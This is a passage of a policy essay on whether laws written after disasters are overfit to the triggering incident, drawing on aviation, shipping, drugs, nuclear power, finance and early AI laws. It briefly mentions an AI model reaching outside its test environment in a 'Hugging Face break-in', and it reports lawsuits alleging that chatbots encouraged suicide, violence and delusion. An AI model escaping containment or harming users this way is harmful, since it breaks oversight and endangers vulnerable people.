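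The rule is easier to defend than its critics usually allow. The captain had only about 600 hours when Colgan hired him in 2005, and an NTSB expert said that he had not built "a good foundation" early in his career. Under the new rule he would have joined an airline later and with more practice. But 900 more hours in small aircraft might have taught him little about recovering an airliner from a stall. The FAA itself accepted that some hours are more useful than others. According to International Airport Review, the FAA let military pilots qualify as first officers with 750 hours, and graduates with aviation degrees with 1,000 or 1,250.

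The rest of the 2010 law fitted the crash better. It required training in stall recovery, new limits on fatigue, and a database in which airlines could look up the past failures of pilots they were thinking of hiring. In February 2019, Atlas Air Flight 3591, a cargo plane, crashed in Texas, killing all three people on board. The first officer, who had about 5,000 flight hours and a history of failed training, had reacted wrongly when someone in the cockpit accidentally switched on an automatic mode. Investigators listed the FAA's delay in creating the database among the contributing factors, and the agency did not issue the final rule until 2021. The FAA had put the hours requirement into effect on time, perhaps because setting a minimum number of hours is much easier than building a working database.

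Supporters of the hours rule can point to the good safety record of US passenger airlines after the Colgan crash, though that record does not show how much the rule contributed. No accident on these airlines killed more than one person until January 2025, when a regional jet and an Army helicopter collided near Washington and 67 people died. Stall training and limits on pilot fatigue also came in over that period, and flying had already been getting safer for decades.

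### Lifeboats after the Titanic

The Titanic had lifeboat places for 1,178 of the roughly 2,200 people on board when it sank in April 1912, and about 1,500 died. The ship met British lifeboat rules, which had been written for smaller ships. The rules based the number of boats on a ship's tonnage, but the scale stopped at 10,000 tons, and the Titanic was over 46,000.

In January 1914 an international conference in London agreed that ships should have lifeboat places for everyone. It also agreed on a continuous radio watch and an ice patrol, so the response to the Titanic disaster was not especially narrow. The First World War kept the convention from taking full effect, but some governments and shipping companies adopted parts of it.

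Having lifeboats for everyone helps most when a ship sinks slowly. The Titanic took more than two and a half hours to sink and stayed fairly level, which gave the crew time to launch most of its boats. The Empress of Ireland, a liner that did have enough boats for everyone, collided with another ship in the St Lawrence River in May 1914. It sank in about 14 minutes and leaned so far over that the crew could launch only a few boats. About 1,000 people died. Closed portholes and watertight doors might have kept the ship afloat for longer.

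The US Seamen's Act of March 1915 included lifeboat requirements. On 24 July the Eastland, an excursion steamer still tied to its dock in the Chicago River, rolled over and killed 844 people. Its owners had added three lifeboats and six rafts three weeks earlier.

The transport historian George Hilton argued in *Eastland* (1995) that this extra weight high on the ship was decisive, because the ship had carried similar crowds without capsizing. A Great Lakes steamship manager had warned Congress that more lifeboats would make some lake vessels top-heavy. Others put more blame on the ship or its crew. The Eastland had nearly capsized in 1904, long before anyone added the lifeboats, and its stability depended on water tanks that the crew filled and emptied by hand. In 1935 a federal appeals court blamed the chief engineer's handling of those tanks.

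These explanations are compatible, since a ship with almost no margin of safety may need only a little more weight to tip over. It is less clear that the law compelled the owners to add that weight. The lifeboat provisions had not yet taken effect, and the owners had a commercial reason to install the extra boats and rafts early, because with them they got permission to carry 2,500 people instead of 2,183.

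If Hilton is right, the lifeboat rule was both too narrow and too broad. It dealt with only one way for a ship to sink, and it applied a lesson from the open Atlantic to lake steamers that differed greatly from the Titanic. Both the charge of overfitting and Schauer and Zeckhauser's warning about extending a rule beyond cases that resemble the original apply here.

### Emergency management after September 2001

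After the attacks of September 2001, Congress reorganised a part of government that had performed fairly well. Birkland argues in *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era* that local emergency services in New York and at the Pentagon responded well given the scale of the attacks. The failures were in other areas, such as intelligence and immigration control. Yet when Congress put the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) under the new Department of Homeland Security in November 2002, it also took away the agency's preparedness work. The FBI and the CIA, which were much better placed to stop an attack, stayed outside the department.

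Moving FEMA was mistargeted as a way to prevent hijackings, and it also changed what local officials prepared for. Emergency managers had favoured an "all-hazards" approach, which uses the same plans and skills for floods, accidents and attacks. After the move, federal money paid for equipment against chemical, biological and nuclear terrorism, and federal plans relied on scenarios that ranked homeland security threats above ordinary natural disasters.

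Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf Coast on 29 August 2005 and killed more than 1,000 people. The national response plan was only months old. Federal help was slow, and even the Secretary of Homeland Security eventually said that most of the problems were in FEMA.

Accounts differ on how much of this the reorganisation caused. Birkland shows that FEMA's decline began earlier. In 2001, before the attacks, the Bush administration cancelled Project Impact, a programme that helped communities to reduce damage from future disasters. Birkland notes that people credited the programme with limiting the damage in Seattle from an earthquake that February, although there was little firm evidence that it worked. New Orleans also failed to carry out its own emergency plan. The administration's review argued that Katrina would have overwhelmed any response, while other researchers thought the old FEMA would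 have held up for longer. The reorganisation may have made the rescue worse, but the city flooded because its floodwalls had flaws in their design and construction.

In 2006 Congress responded to Hurricane Katrina by returning the preparedness work to FEMA. Federal officials then began rewriting the national plan with almost no input from state and local emergency managers. Birkland sees this as part of a habit of treating each failure as proof that Washington needs more control.

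### The Oil Pollution Act

The Exxon Valdez ran onto a reef in Alaska on 24 March 1989 and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. The Oil Pollution Act followed in August 1990. Its best-known provision required new tankers to have double hulls, with a gap between the outer plating and the oil tanks, and phased out older tankers by 2015.

The double-hull rule fitted the accident reasonably well. The Coast Guard estimated that a double hull would have cut the Exxon Valdez spill by more than half. *The Effectiveness of Double Hulls in Reducing Vessel-Accident Oil Spillage* (Yip, Talley and Jin, 2011) estimated that double hulls reduced the average spill by 62% in tanker accidents, but by only 20% in barge accidents. The rule doesn't explain all of the improvement in tanker safety, since large spills had been declining around the world since the 1970s.

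The next great American oil spill came from a well rather than a tanker, so double hulls had no bearing on it. On 20 April 2010 the well blew out beneath the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon in the Gulf of Mexico. Eleven workers died, and oil flowed from the seabed for 87 days. Even by the lowest official figure, the spill was about twelve times the size of the Exxon Valdez spill.

Other parts of the same law covered spills from both ships and wells. They made whoever was responsible for a spill pay for the clean-up and for damage to natural resources. The law also created a fund for spills and gave the federal government stronger powers to direct the response. In 2016 a court approved a settlement of about $20.8 billion between BP and the government, of which up to $8.8 billion was for natural resources.

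These broader provisions also had weaknesses. The law capped damages from an offshore well, excluding most clean-up costs, at $75 million, a tiny sum for a spill of this size. BP waived the cap, which would not have applied anyway if a court found gross negligence. The law also required companies to plan for a worst-case spill, a duty that covered the blowout. But the regulator had accepted a BP plan for the Gulf of Mexico that nobody seems to have read closely, since it listed walruses among the local wildlife and none live there.

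It would be unfair to call the whole Act a failure for not preventing the blowout, since other laws governed drilling safety and a different agency enforced them. But Congress might have examined those laws as well if it had seen Exxon Valdez as a warning about oil, and not just about tankers.

### Drug laws after two disasters

In 1937 an American company dissolved an antibacterial drug in a poisonous solvent and sold it as Elixir Sulfanilamide. It killed more than 100 people, many of them children. In June 1938 Congress passed a law requiring manufacturers to show that any new drug was safe before they sold it, whereas a law overfit to this disaster would have banned the solvent.

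That requirement was tested in September 1960, when a company applied to sell the sedative thalidomide in the United States. Frances Kelsey, the medical officer reviewing the application at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), repeatedly found the evidence of safety inadequate. She did not know at first that thalidomide caused birth defects and was more concerned about reports of nerve damage. But because the company had to prove the drug was safe, she could refuse approval without knowing exactly what was wrong with it. Around 10,000 babies were born with malformations in other countries, while the FDA counted 17 in the United States.

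The 1938 law therefore caught a failure that its drafters had not imagined, but stopping it also took a stubborn official. Applications took effect automatically unless the FDA objected within a set period, so a less careful reviewer might have let this one through.

American newspapers did not make thalidomide a national story until July 1962. President Kennedy signed a new drug law less than three months later, on 10 October. Much of the law came from a bill by Senator Estes Kefauver, who had started hearings on the drug industry in 1959 out of concern over high prices. Congress removed his main proposals on patents and prices but kept a requirement that manufacturers prove their drugs effective as well as safe.

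The 1962 law required proof of effectiveness, which was mistargeted because thalidomide worked well as a sedative and would have passed. Other provisions did fit the event. The company had distributed more than two million thalidomide tablets to American doctors for supposed trials, and many patients did not know the drug was experimental. The law tightened control over such trials and generally required the patient's consent.

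The effectiveness requirement turned out to matter a great deal anyway. The FDA applied it to drugs that had come on the market since 1938 and found about 1,000 of roughly 3,400 products ineffective. The next serious failure was the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device sold in the United States from 1971 to 1974, which caused severe infections and some deaths. Its makers did not have to prove it safe before selling it, because even this broad law required such proof only for drugs. Congress closed much of that gap in 1976.

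Critics of the 1962 law mainly argue that it went too far. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that it had cut the number of new drugs by more than half, at a cost to patients that exceeded the savings from avoiding useless medicines. Defenders reply that the decline had begun before 1962 and also occurred in other countries. If Peltzman was right, the law was an overreaction but not overfit.

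### Three Mile Island

A valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979 and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close the valve, but it made the valve appear to have closed. The operators, who thought the reactor had too much water, cut back the emergency supply, and about half the core melted.

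President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny, which reported at the end of October. It looked beyond the obvious remedy of a better valve or a better light, and concluded that the basic problems were with people and organisations more than with equipment. It could also learn from a near miss in September 1977, when the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and the operators had also cut back the cooling water before they realised their mistake. An engineer at the company that built both reactors had asked for clearer instructions to operators, but the company had not sent them out in time.

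Most of the reform after the accident came from the nuclear regulator, which did not need a new law from Congress for each change. It required better training, control rooms and emergency plans. The nuclear companies set up an institute to inspect one another's plants.

The change in emergency procedures is the most relevant to overfitting. Before the accident, operators had to identify the type of accident and then follow the instructions for it, which didn't help if they got it wrong or the manual didn't cover it. The new procedures told them to respond to symptoms, such as falling pressure or a lack of cooling, whatever the cause. A rule written after one accident therefore made operators less dependent on anyone having foreseen the next one.

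No American reactor has melted down since, in more than 4,000 reactor-years of operation. That is encouraging, but one meltdown is a poor basis for estimating how many there would have been without the reforms. Unplanned shutdowns also became much rarer, but companies had their own reason to avoid them because they lose revenue when a reactor is off. Critics blame the new requirements for making nuclear power more expensive, but orders for reactors had already collapsed before the accident.

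The reforms improved training for emergencies but did nothing about slow corrosion. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, the site of the 1977 near miss, found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving less than a centimetre of lining to contain the pressure. The regulator had let the owner postpone an inspection.

### What separated the two groups

The narrow rules mostly specify an object or a number, such as shoes, bottles, lifeboats, hours of flying or a second hull. The broad ones impose a duty that applies whatever causes the harm. For example, a drug company must show that its product is safe, and an oil company must pay for what it spills. Broad rules are plausibly more likely to help with the next failure, because writing them does not require guessing what it will be.

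The Oil Pollution Act is the best comparison, since the same legislators wrote both narrow and broad provisions after the same spill. The liability rules applied to Deepwater Horizon, but the double-hull rule for tankers was irrelevant. However, liability mostly paid for damage after it happened, whereas double hulls kept oil out of the sea. If the next spill had come from a tanker, the narrow double-hull rule might have looked better.

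Other explanations fit these cases less well. Congress passed the broad 1962 drug law within three months of the public outcry but took nearly eighteen months to pass the narrow pilot rule, so the broad reforms were not slower. Investigations didn't guarantee a good fit either, since legislators had the NTSB's findings on Colgan and still set a minimum number of flight hours that both pilots had exceeded. An older bill helped in 1962, but Kemeny's commission started work only after the accident.

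A more serious rival explanation is that terrorists, unlike valves, adapt to rules, so airport rules may look overfit however well officials write them. The emergency-management case does not fit the hypothesis neatly either, because its main fault was to reorganise the wrong agency. The comparison is also partly circular, because a rule with general wording will apply to more events, though it still has to prevent some of them. Finally, these cases are famous, and a less selective set, or one that included financial legislation, might not show the same pattern.

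If the hypothesis is right, a duty to show that a model cannot reach outside systems would be a better response to the Hugging Face break-in than a rule requiring test environments to be isolated in a particular way. But a general duty depends more on whoever enforces it. The 1938 drug law worked against thalidomide because Kelsey kept asking for better evidence. Under the Oil Pollution Act, the planning duty failed because officials approved a plan for the Gulf of Mexico that included protecting walruses, which don't live there.

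## Does the pattern hold beyond chosen cases?

The rules on airport screening, lifeboats and double hulls are famous partly because something else went wrong after they were adopted. When a rule works and nothing else goes wrong, there is no accident to investigate and few people write about it. Well-known disasters will therefore make rules look more overfit than they are.

The distortion can be large. Suppose again that a narrow rule stops 90% of incidents of the type that prompted it and none of any other type. If that type would have made up 70% of later incidents, the rule prevents 63% of the total. Of the 37% that still happen, about four in five are of other types. Someone who studied only the incidents that still happened would say the rule didn't cover most of them, although it had prevented nearly two thirds of those that would have happened without it.

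A fair test would start from a list of serious incidents chosen without regard to whether a law followed. For each law that did follow, people who did not know what happened next would judge whether it would have prevented the original incident and which other known dangers it covered. Researchers would then compare each law with laws from quieter times, or from places that had not had the incident, and count later harm of each type. The best available studies each do only part of this.

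### The iron law of financial regulation

Finance has the most developed general theory. In *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* (2014), the Yale law professor Roberta Romano describes a recurring sequence in the United States. After a crisis, Congress passes a major law before anyone knows much about what went wrong, using ready-made proposals that often fit the problem badly. She argues that the law is bound to contain errors because financial markets change quickly and unpredictably, and that the American system of checks and balances makes those errors hard to correct. Each crisis adds more rules to the existing ones.

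Romano's first premise, as she stated it in 2014, is too broad. She wrote that enactment is "invariably crisis driven", but 15 of the 25 major banking laws in her later data passed outside a crisis. Romano (2025), in *The Crisis-Driven Politics of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, replies to critics that she claims Congress always legislates after a financial crisis, not that it legislates only then. This version is easier to defend, but it rests on only three crises.

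The premise about poor information is more convincing. Economists published a leading account of the 2008 crisis in 2012, two years after Congress passed its main response. Romano notes that new data raised doubts about that account as late as 2021. Lawmakers who wait for experts to agree may wait more than a decade.

The use of ready-made proposals fits Kingdon's account of policy windows, but it is hard to reconcile with the charge of overfitting. In *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law*, Romano complains that Congress recycles proposals designed for quite different problems. Such a law would usually be mistargeted rather than overfit to the incident.

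As evidence that laws are hard to revise, Romano points out that Congress took eleven years to make fairly small changes to a 1977 law on foreign bribery, and decades to repeal the separation of commercial from investment banking that it had imposed in 1933. Companies may also come to like a burdensome rule once they have paid to comply with it. Lloyd Blankfein, then chief executive of Goldman Sachs, said in 2015 that regulation "acts as a bit of a moat around our business". But the obstacles to revision also protect good laws. Some people blame the 1999 repeal for the 2008 crisis, and they would call the long delay before the repeal a success.

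### Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, after accounting frauds at the energy company Enron and the telephone company WorldCom. The Act required company boards to have independent audit committees, limited the other services that auditors could sell to the companies they audited, and made executives certify their financial controls. Reformers had advocated many of these measures for years.

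Romano (2005), in *Quack Corporate Governance*, reviewed the research on such measures and found little support for them. None of the four studies then available on audit committees and company performance found that independence helped. Enron had an audit committee of outside directors, chaired by a former dean of Stanford's business school. If Romano is right, the requirement for independent audit committees was mistargeted, since Enron already appeared to meet it.

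Performance is an odd test of a committee that is supposed to catch false accounts, but Romano also found little evidence that the measures reduced audit failures. She adds that they did nothing to help banks survive the crisis of 2007 to 2009, which is a weaker criticism because Congress wrote the Act to prevent fraud at public companies, not bank runs. In *SOX after Ten Years*, a review of more than 120 papers, Coates and Srinivasan (2014) concluded that financial reporting seemed to have improved, but that there was only weak evidence that the Act was the cause. They also found that the Act's costs had fallen over time, partly because regulators changed how they applied it.

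The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 was Congress's main response to the financial crisis. At 848 pages, it was about 13 times as long as Sarbanes-Oxley, but Romano argues that it still left out two central causes of the crisis. One was the run on "shadow banks", firms that borrow short-term and lend long-term like banks but without deposit insurance. The other was the role of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that guaranteed mortgages and had bought large amounts of risky mortgage securities.

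Dodd-Frank required companies that packaged mortgages into securities to keep 5% of the risk in many cases, on the theory that they had been careless because they could sell all of it. Romano argues that many of these companies had kept much of the risk, and that their losses on it helped bring them down. On this view, the rule was based on a misreading of the crisis and could make the next one worse. The Act also made companies disclose their use of minerals from conflict zones and the ratio of their chief executive's pay to the median employee's, neither of which had anything to do with the crisis.

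Congress left much of the detail to regulators. Four years later, they had missed 45% of the Act's 280 deadlines and finished just over half of its 398 required rules. Romano treats the delay as a sign of a badly designed law. The delay also gave regulators time, which she says Congress lacked, to learn more about the crisis before they wrote the rules.

Dodd-Frank is still not a clear example of an overfit law, because it is too large for a single verdict to mean much. Some of its provisions were arguably mistargeted and others were unrelated to the crisis, but the power it created to supervise any financial company whose failure could endanger the system did not depend on mortgages.

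### What Romano counted

In *Are There Empirical Foundations for the Iron Law of Financial Regulation?*, Romano (2024) used a complete list of laws instead of chosen examples. She took her crises from the economic literature: the Great Depression (1929–33), the savings and loan crisis (1984–91), in which over 2,000 institutions failed, and the global financial crisis (2007–10). She took her laws from a list of the most important banking statutes compiled by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, and kept the 25 that dealt specifically with financial institutions, dating from 1927 to 2010. A law counts as crisis-driven if Congress passed it during a crisis or within two years of its end, which gives ten crisis laws and 15 others. The data exclude Sarbanes-Oxley because it applies to public companies in general.

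Romano measured regulation by counting words that usually impose an obligation ("shall", "must", "may not", "prohibited" and "required"), and complexity by counting words that introduce a condition, such as "if", "except" and "unless". She applied the same counts to the federal banking regulations in force from 1915 to 2015. The 2025 paper, a workshop draft, examines how Congress passed the same 25 laws.

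| Measure | Crisis laws | Other laws |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of words that impose an obligation | 1,220 | 339 |
| Average number of words that introduce a condition | 612 | 218 |
| *New York Times* front-page stories on banking in the year before the final vote (average) | 39.6 | 2.1 |
| Bills with a committee hearing | 4 of 10 | 10 or 11 of 15 (the draft gives both) |
| House debate under a rule that restricted amendments | 7 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
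| House votes with most of one party against most of the other | 5 of 9 | 0 of 14 |

The denominators differ because some banking laws passed as parts of larger bills or reached the House floor by another route.

Crises make major laws more likely. At least one law on Romano's list passed in 10 of the 21 years that fell in a crisis or the two years after it (48%), compared with 12 of the other 63 years (19%). A difference this large is hard to attribute to chance. She also found that crisis laws cluster in time and other laws do not, but her definition weakens this evidence, because a law has to pass near a crisis to count as a crisis law.

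In the one or two years after a crisis law passed, the word counts in banking regulations also grew 2.5 to 6.7 times as fast as after other laws, depending on the measure. This comparison uses only 16 or 17 laws, because Romano had to leave out those that passed too close together to separate their effects.

She then checked whether the results reflected a general growth in regulation over the century. The difference between the two groups of laws remained after she controlled for the year. The number of agencies in the full count had risen, but the growth in regulations looked similar when she counted only those from the three oldest banking agencies. Her main results also held when she defined a crisis law as one passed within one year of a crisis instead of two.

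But rules grew at very different rates around the three crises. Words of obligation in banking regulations grew by about 12% a year around the Great Depression and 10.8% around the global financial crisis, but by only 2.4% around the savings and loan crisis. They also grew by more than 10% a year from 1961 to 1976, when there was no banking crisis and Congress passed only one major banking law, so regulators can evidently add rules quickly without a crisis or much major legislation.

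### Hurry and party politics

The 2025 paper offers an explanation for the weak response to the savings and loan crisis. Congress passed five of the six laws responding to that crisis while the president belonged to the other party, so the majority had to compromise. The two great expansions came under Democratic presidents with large Democratic majorities. Romano now attributes the iron law to a crisis combined with a large, united majority, rather than to the crisis alone. This makes the theory more precise but leaves only two episodes that fit it well. If the same holds for AI, a Congress facing a president of the other party will respond less forcefully to an incident.

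Romano also examined whether Congress deliberates less in a crisis. Her best evidence comes from the House of Representatives, whose leaders can prevent members from offering amendments to a bill on the floor. They did so for every crisis law since the 1980s that came up under a special rule for debate. Such restrictions became more common for all kinds of bills over the period, but crisis laws were still more likely to face them after she accounted for that trend. The Senate also agreed unanimously to take up only one of nine crisis laws, compared with eight of the 13 other laws for which she had data.

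The evidence on hearings is weaker. Crisis bills had hearings less often, but the difference is not statistically significant. Hearings on bills had also become rarer in general, and Romano could not tell whether the difference came from that decline or from the crises. Her count also leaves out hearings about the crisis itself, where members could have learned about its causes.

As a final check, she used principal components analysis, which reduces many variables to a few dimensions so that similar laws appear close together on a chart. Crisis laws and other laws formed clearly separate groups, and they remained separate when she left out the word counts and used only media coverage, procedure and politics. This is good evidence that Congress passes the two kinds of law in different circumstances.

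### More regulation or a worse fit?

Romano's data do not measure fit. There is no accepted measure of the quality of a law's content, so she infers it from the procedure. The inference is reasonable, since a hearing can expose a drafting error and an amendment can fix it. But good information does not guarantee a good fit, as the pilot rule after the Colgan Air crash showed. Romano also says that more regulation, or more complex regulation, is not necessarily bad policy.

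The count of conditions is her closest measure of overfitting, because each "if" or "unless" can narrow a rule, as a feature of an incident does when drafters write it into a statute. Yet crisis laws were on average less conditional relative to how much they demanded. They had about one conditional word for every two words of obligation, while the other laws had nearly two for every three. A condition may also be unrelated to the incident, for instance if a company lobbied for an exemption.

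The Berkeley economist Francesco Trebbi (2024) raised several objections to the paper at a conference, in *Discussion of “Are There Empirical Foundations for the Iron Law”*. Proving that a law contains unsuitable provisions requires working out what a suitable law would have looked like, which Romano had not tried to do. A crisis may also teach lawmakers something, in which case a long and complex response could be the right one. And the results might depend on counting only banking crises. Trebbi included currency and inflation crises and counted 12 episodes, covering 32 of the 102 years from 1915 to 2016, which makes it hard to tell which crisis a law is responding to.

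Trebbi's other main objection is to the word counts, which do not distinguish regulation from deregulation. A law that repeals a rule needs words too, and a short law can confer great power. For example, the sentence "The agency may set any safety standard for AI models that it considers necessary" contains none of the five words of obligation. Trebbi and two co-authors had built an alternative measure from the cost of complying with regulation. It gave different results from the word counts for oil and gas, credit cards and universities, but similar results for hospitals. Romano replies that a similar cost-based index generally rises and falls with the word counts, and that the employment data used to build it do not go back far enough to study a full century.

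### Would calmer laws exist?

John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, gave the best-known reply to Romano in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012). He argues that ordinary investors and taxpayers are numerous but rarely organise, because each has little at stake in financial regulation, while a small number of banks have a great deal at stake and lobby all the time. Only a crisis makes the public angry enough to outweigh them. If Coffee is right, comparing a hasty law with a careful one is misleading, because in calm times the industry would have blocked the careful one. For the same reason, he opposes Romano's proposal to give crisis laws an expiry date.

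Coffee expects regulation to follow a "sine curve", rising after a crisis and falling as the public loses interest. Romano finds no such curve in the word counts, which rise over the century with only a few short dips. After the largest dip, in the late 1990s, the counts passed their old peak within three years. But the counts would not show whether officials enforced existing rules less strictly.

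The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 gives some support to both sides. In 2018 Congress had raised the threshold for Dodd-Frank's automatic stricter supervision from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion, so the loosening that Coffee predicted applied to it. But the stricter rules might not have caught the problem. The bank lost money on safe long-term bonds because interest rates had risen. The Federal Reserve's main stress test for 2022 drew a reasonable lesson from 2008 and assumed a deep recession with short-term rates near zero, not the rising rates that hurt the bank.

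Legal historians have challenged the iron law on different grounds. Their work on seven major financial laws, from the Federal Reserve Act of 1913 to the pandemic relief act of 2020, describes a much less regular process, which could begin with a close election or a huge bank merger as well as with a crisis. Advocates rarely passed their ready-made proposals without large changes, because they had to assemble a temporary coalition for each bill. If this is typical, Congress has more opportunity than Romano suggests to adapt an old proposal to the new problem, and also more opportunity to tailor it too closely to that problem. However, the historians chose the seven laws, so their account raises the same doubts about selection as any other set of famous cases.

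### Guns, reactors and airlines

Mass shootings allow a better comparison, because there are many of them and each American state makes its own gun laws. *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2020) uses 25 years of state legislation, including more than 20,000 bills, to compare states that had just had a mass shooting with states that had not. A mass shooting increased the number of gun bills in a state by about 15% over the following year. Mass shootings cause a very small share of gun deaths, but per death they led to about 66 times as many bills as other gun homicides. This is what one would expect if vivid events distort lawmakers' sense of the problem.

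Where Republicans controlled the legislature, the number of enacted laws that loosened gun restrictions roughly doubled in the year after a shooting. Where Democrats were in control, the researchers found no significant effect on new laws. Legislators seem to have used the event to pass what they already favoured, so the party in power would be a better guide to the resulting law than the details of the shooting. An incident can therefore change how many laws pass without determining their content. The study counted laws and did not test whether they would have prevented the shooting, so it doesn't show whether they were overfit, mistargeted or neither.

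*Policy Shock* (2017), edited by Edward Balleisen and three colleagues at Duke University, contains ten case studies of how industrialised democracies responded to offshore oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises. The responses ranged from cosmetic gestures that disguised inaction to stricter standards and the reorganisation of whole agencies. Countries also responded differently to the same event, the Fukushima nuclear accident of March 2011. Germany closed its oldest reactors within months and set a date to abandon nuclear power. The American regulator let reactors keep running but ordered their operators to prepare for extreme natural events beyond those the plants were designed for, not only tsunamis like the one that struck Japan. These cases show that no single kind of response is inevitable, but ten are too few to show how often each kind occurs.

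Research on companies comes closest to testing whether narrow experience leads to poor protection. In *Learning from Complexity*, Haunschild and Sullivan (2002) studied accidents and less serious incidents at US airlines from 1983 to 1997, and found that airlines whose earlier accidents had more varied causes went on to have lower accident rates. They suggest that people search harder when the causes are mixed, but settle for an easy explanation, such as pilot error, when there is a single cause. The benefit was mainly for specialist airlines, which ran a narrower range of operations.

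The airline study gives some reason to expect that a legislature acting on one incident will write an overfit rule, because it has no variety of causes to learn from. But an airline is a poor model of a legislature. An airline can change a checklist in a week and see the results on thousands of flights, and it suffers directly from its own mistakes. Legislators get slower and weaker feedback, so they could learn less well, but they can also call witnesses from every company in the industry.

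Solid evidence from American banking shows that crises make major laws more likely and that Congress passes those laws with more partisanship and tighter limits on amendments. The gun study supports the more general claim that rare, vivid events get far more legislative attention than their share of the harm would justify. Haste and distorted attention plausibly lead to overfit rules, but nobody has yet checked which later harms a full set of laws covered. Any probability that someone puts on the first major AI law being overfit is therefore based on selected cases and a reading of the bill itself.

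## What laws have followed particular AI harms so far?

Governments have already introduced AI rules in response to robocalls that imitated a president, suicides by teenagers who used chatbots, large numbers of sexualised images, and dangerous driving by robotaxis. Most of these rules cover more than a repeat of the same incident, but each leaves out a closely related harm.

| Incident | Response | Time between them |
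|---|---|---|
| October 2023: a Cruise robotaxi drags a pedestrian in San Francisco | California suspends Cruise's driverless permits | 22 days |
| January 2024: robocalls imitate President Biden's voice | US regulator rules that AI voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law | 18 days |
| February 2024: a 14-year-old user of Character.AI dies by suicide | California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243 | About 20 months |
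| December 2025: users of the social network X make sexualised images of real people with its chatbot, Grok | EU bans AI systems that make intimate images without consent | Just over 6 months to adopt, 11 to take effect |
| November 2026: Waymo robotaxis enter a closed construction area | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from freeways | 6 days |

The three quick responses came from agencies that already had the legal power to act. The two new laws took far longer.

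### The Biden robocall

Shortly before New Hampshire's Democratic primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received a call in which an AI imitation of Biden's voice urged them to stay at home. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telephone networks, responded by ruling that AI-generated voices are "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. The agency had already opened an inquiry into AI and robocalls in November 2023 (Akin Gump, *FCC Ruling on AI-Generated Robocalls Reflects Focus on Artificial Intelligence*, 2024), and 26 state attorneys general had sent comments (Davis Wright Tremaine, *FCC Declares AI Robocalls Subject to Federal Telemarketing Regulation*, 2024).

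*FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024) explains that robocalls with AI voices remain legal under the FCC's ruling if they meet the restrictions on any other artificial or prerecorded voice. The headline of the agency's press release (FCC, 2024) overstated the ruling by announcing that AI voices in robocalls were now illegal. Telemarketers, for example, can use them but generally need the recipient's written consent. They can't avoid this requirement by having a live agent operate the artificial voice, according to Inside Global Tech's *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies* (2024).

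The ruling therefore applies well beyond elections, including to criminals who use cloned voices to extort money. It added less protection against calls like the Biden ones, which were recordings, because the 1991 law already restricted prerecorded voices. The FCC fined the political consultant behind the calls $6 million under rules against falsified caller ID.

The ruling also covers only phone calls, so it does nothing about fake voices that reach voters by other routes. Days before Slovakia's election in September 2023, a fake recording of a party leader discussing how to rig the vote spread on social media. The ruling is well aimed at phone fraud, but it is overfit to the telephone as a way to protect elections.

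### Chatbots and suicide

In October 2024 the mother of a 14-year-old boy in Florida sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters that users can befriend. Lawsuits from this period alleged that chatbots had facilitated suicide, fostered dependency or put engagement ahead of safety, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Digital Policy Alert's *Bill amending the California Business and Professions Code* records that California legislators introduced SB 243 on 30 January 2025. During the debate, the parents of a 16-year-old Californian sued OpenAI over his death. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 13 October.

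The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers any chatbot that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service, as well as some video-game characters and simple voice assistants. This definition is broad enough to include many general-purpose chatbots. A law based only on the Florida case might have covered only apps that offer artificial friends and missed general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, which the Californian boy had first used for schoolwork.

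The duties are narrower. Operators must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide or self-harm, which includes referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If they know a user is a minor, they must also disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind the user every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

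SB 243 imposes no duty to prevent chatbots from encouraging violence against other people, eating disorders or delusions. The danger of violence was already public when legislators introduced the bill. Seven weeks earlier, families in Texas had sued Character.AI, alleging that a chatbot told a 17-year-old who was complaining about limits on his screen time that it could understand why some children kill their parents. In August 2025 a man in Connecticut killed his mother and himself, and a later lawsuit alleged that ChatGPT had reinforced his belief that she was plotting against him. SB 243 is therefore overfit to suicide and self-harm, but not to one company or type of app.

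Part of the law may also be mistargeted. OpenAI told a court that ChatGPT had directed the Californian boy to seek help more than 100 times, so a duty to refer users to a hotline might not have saved him. The duty to prevent harmful content is more promising, but the law largely lets operators design their own protocols.

On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed a broader bill, AB 1064, which would have kept children from using companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm, violence, drug use or disordered eating. He feared that the bill could amount to a ban on minors' use of these tools. SiliconANGLE's *California introduces new child safety law aimed at AI chatbots* (2025) reports that some child protection groups opposed SB 243, as did industry.

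### Grok and the nudification ban

In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok to alter photographs of real people, mostly women, to show them in revealing clothes. A month earlier, the European Commission had proposed the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the EU's AI Act. The proposal did not ban such tools, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The European Parliament announced in mid-January that it would seek a ban, as Eunews (2026) reports, and the Council, which represents the member states, added one to its negotiating position in March. That month, the Commission confirmed that existing EU law did not ban AI systems capable of making sexually explicit deepfakes, according to The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* (2026).

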